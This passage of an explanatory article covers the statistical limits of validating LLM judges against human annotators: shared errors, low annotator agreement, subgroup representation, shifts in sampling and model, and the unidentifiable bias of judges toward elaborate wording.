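Judges that passed with 300 items needed a median of only 111, and the averages for individual judges ranged from 70 to 225. These figures exclude judges that failed with 300 items, but simulations partly make up for this. In simulations with 100 items, judges that were better than the human annotators passed 88% of the time, and worse ones passed less than 5% of the time. Each item needs at least three human labels, so 100 items still require at least 300.

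### What passing does not show

Both tests compare the judge with the annotators, so neither can detect an error that the judge and annotators share. Calderon and colleagues prove that, in categorical tasks, a judge that always gives the annotators' majority label gets a perfect score on their measure for comparing judges, even where the majority is wrong.

A pass also means little if the annotators hardly agree. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once the annotators' alpha fell below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The three law students who scored human-rights reasoning had an alpha of 0.09, so the test would be uninformative for their scores.

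A judge can match the annotators as a group but represent some of them poorly. On a dataset about the safety of conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the annotators, but only one passed in every group when they tested 13 demographic groups separately. In philosophy, a judge could similarly reflect the dominant school and miss objections that a minority of specialists would raise.

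Finally, the successor test replaces one label in three with the judge's, but once a judge passes, researchers often let it label everything alone. A judge may match a typical annotator and still be less accurate than a panel's majority vote. It may also approve too many traces, so the evaluator should keep using the expert labels to correct its average.

### When the model or the subject changes

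All the corrections assume that the experts labelled a random sample of the traces, that the judge's errors are the same on the remaining traces, and that the experts are right. Sending experts only the traces that look suspicious violates the first assumption, unless the evaluator records each trace's chance of selection and weights the labels accordingly. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most such methods assume a sampling scheme that doesn't depend on earlier results.

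Reusing old labels for a new model also breaks the first assumption, because the labelled traces came from a different model. How much damage this does depends on the method. Suppose an evaluator measures the judge on a model with 77% sound traces, then applies the correction to one with 50%:

| Judge's behaviour on the new model | Judge passes | Old gap subtracted | Old error rates applied | True rate |
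|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70% of flawed traces, as before | 62.5% | 59% | 50% | 50% |
| Catches only 50%, because the flaws are subtler | 72.5% | 69% | 65% | 50% |

The gap between judge and experts changes whenever the share of flawed traces does, but the judge's error rates can stay the same, which is an advantage of the misclassification correction. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this by changing the share of correct answers in the calibration set from about half to 30% or 70%. The misclassification correction's average bias stayed below 0.007, while the bias of the paper's own method, which calibrates the judge's scores, reached 0.14 in either direction. But no correction stays accurate if the error rates change, which can easily happen when a new model makes different mistakes.

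More verdicts from the judge can't reveal such a change. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved a version of this in July for judges that compare two answers. In the usual statistical model, the log-odds that the judge prefers answer A to answer B are:

$$\theta_A - \theta_B + c\,(x_A - x_B) + \kappa$$

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is a feature such as elaborate wording, c is the judge's bias towards that feature, and κ is its bias towards whichever answer comes first. For any number d, adding d times x to every answer's quality and subtracting d from c leaves every prediction unchanged. If an elaborate answer beats a plain one 73% of the time after allowing for order, it may be better, or the judge may be biased towards elaborate answers. In 48 sets of real judgments, the data contained no information to separate the two explanations, and collecting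 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. The evaluator can measure κ, because swapping the order changes an answer's position without changing its quality.

Statistical corrections for wordiness depend on an assumption, usually that wordiness and quality are unrelated. In Xu and colleagues' tests, such a correction helped on one benchmark and did harm on two others. It also helped with five cheaper judges but not with frontier models, so whether a correction helps may depend on the judge.

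They offer two remedies. One is to write the same content in a plain and an elaborate version, so that any difference in the verdicts must come from the wording. This is harder with reasoning traces, where extra explanation can be a real improvement. The other is to check whether the correction brings the judge closer to a few trusted labels. With at least ten trusted labels, the check never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 simulated decisions, though the evidence only supports the claim that it approves one at most 6% of the time. The trusted labels must come from the new model's answers and the new subject.

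The experts can also be wrong when the subject is new. Specialists who reliably spot errors in contract law may miss them in a dispute about moral responsibility, and there may be nobody with more suitable training. Every correction estimates the share of traces that the experts would pass if they read them all. If they would wrongly pass one trace in ten, the corrected figure will be about ten points too high, even with a perfect random sample and a stable judge.
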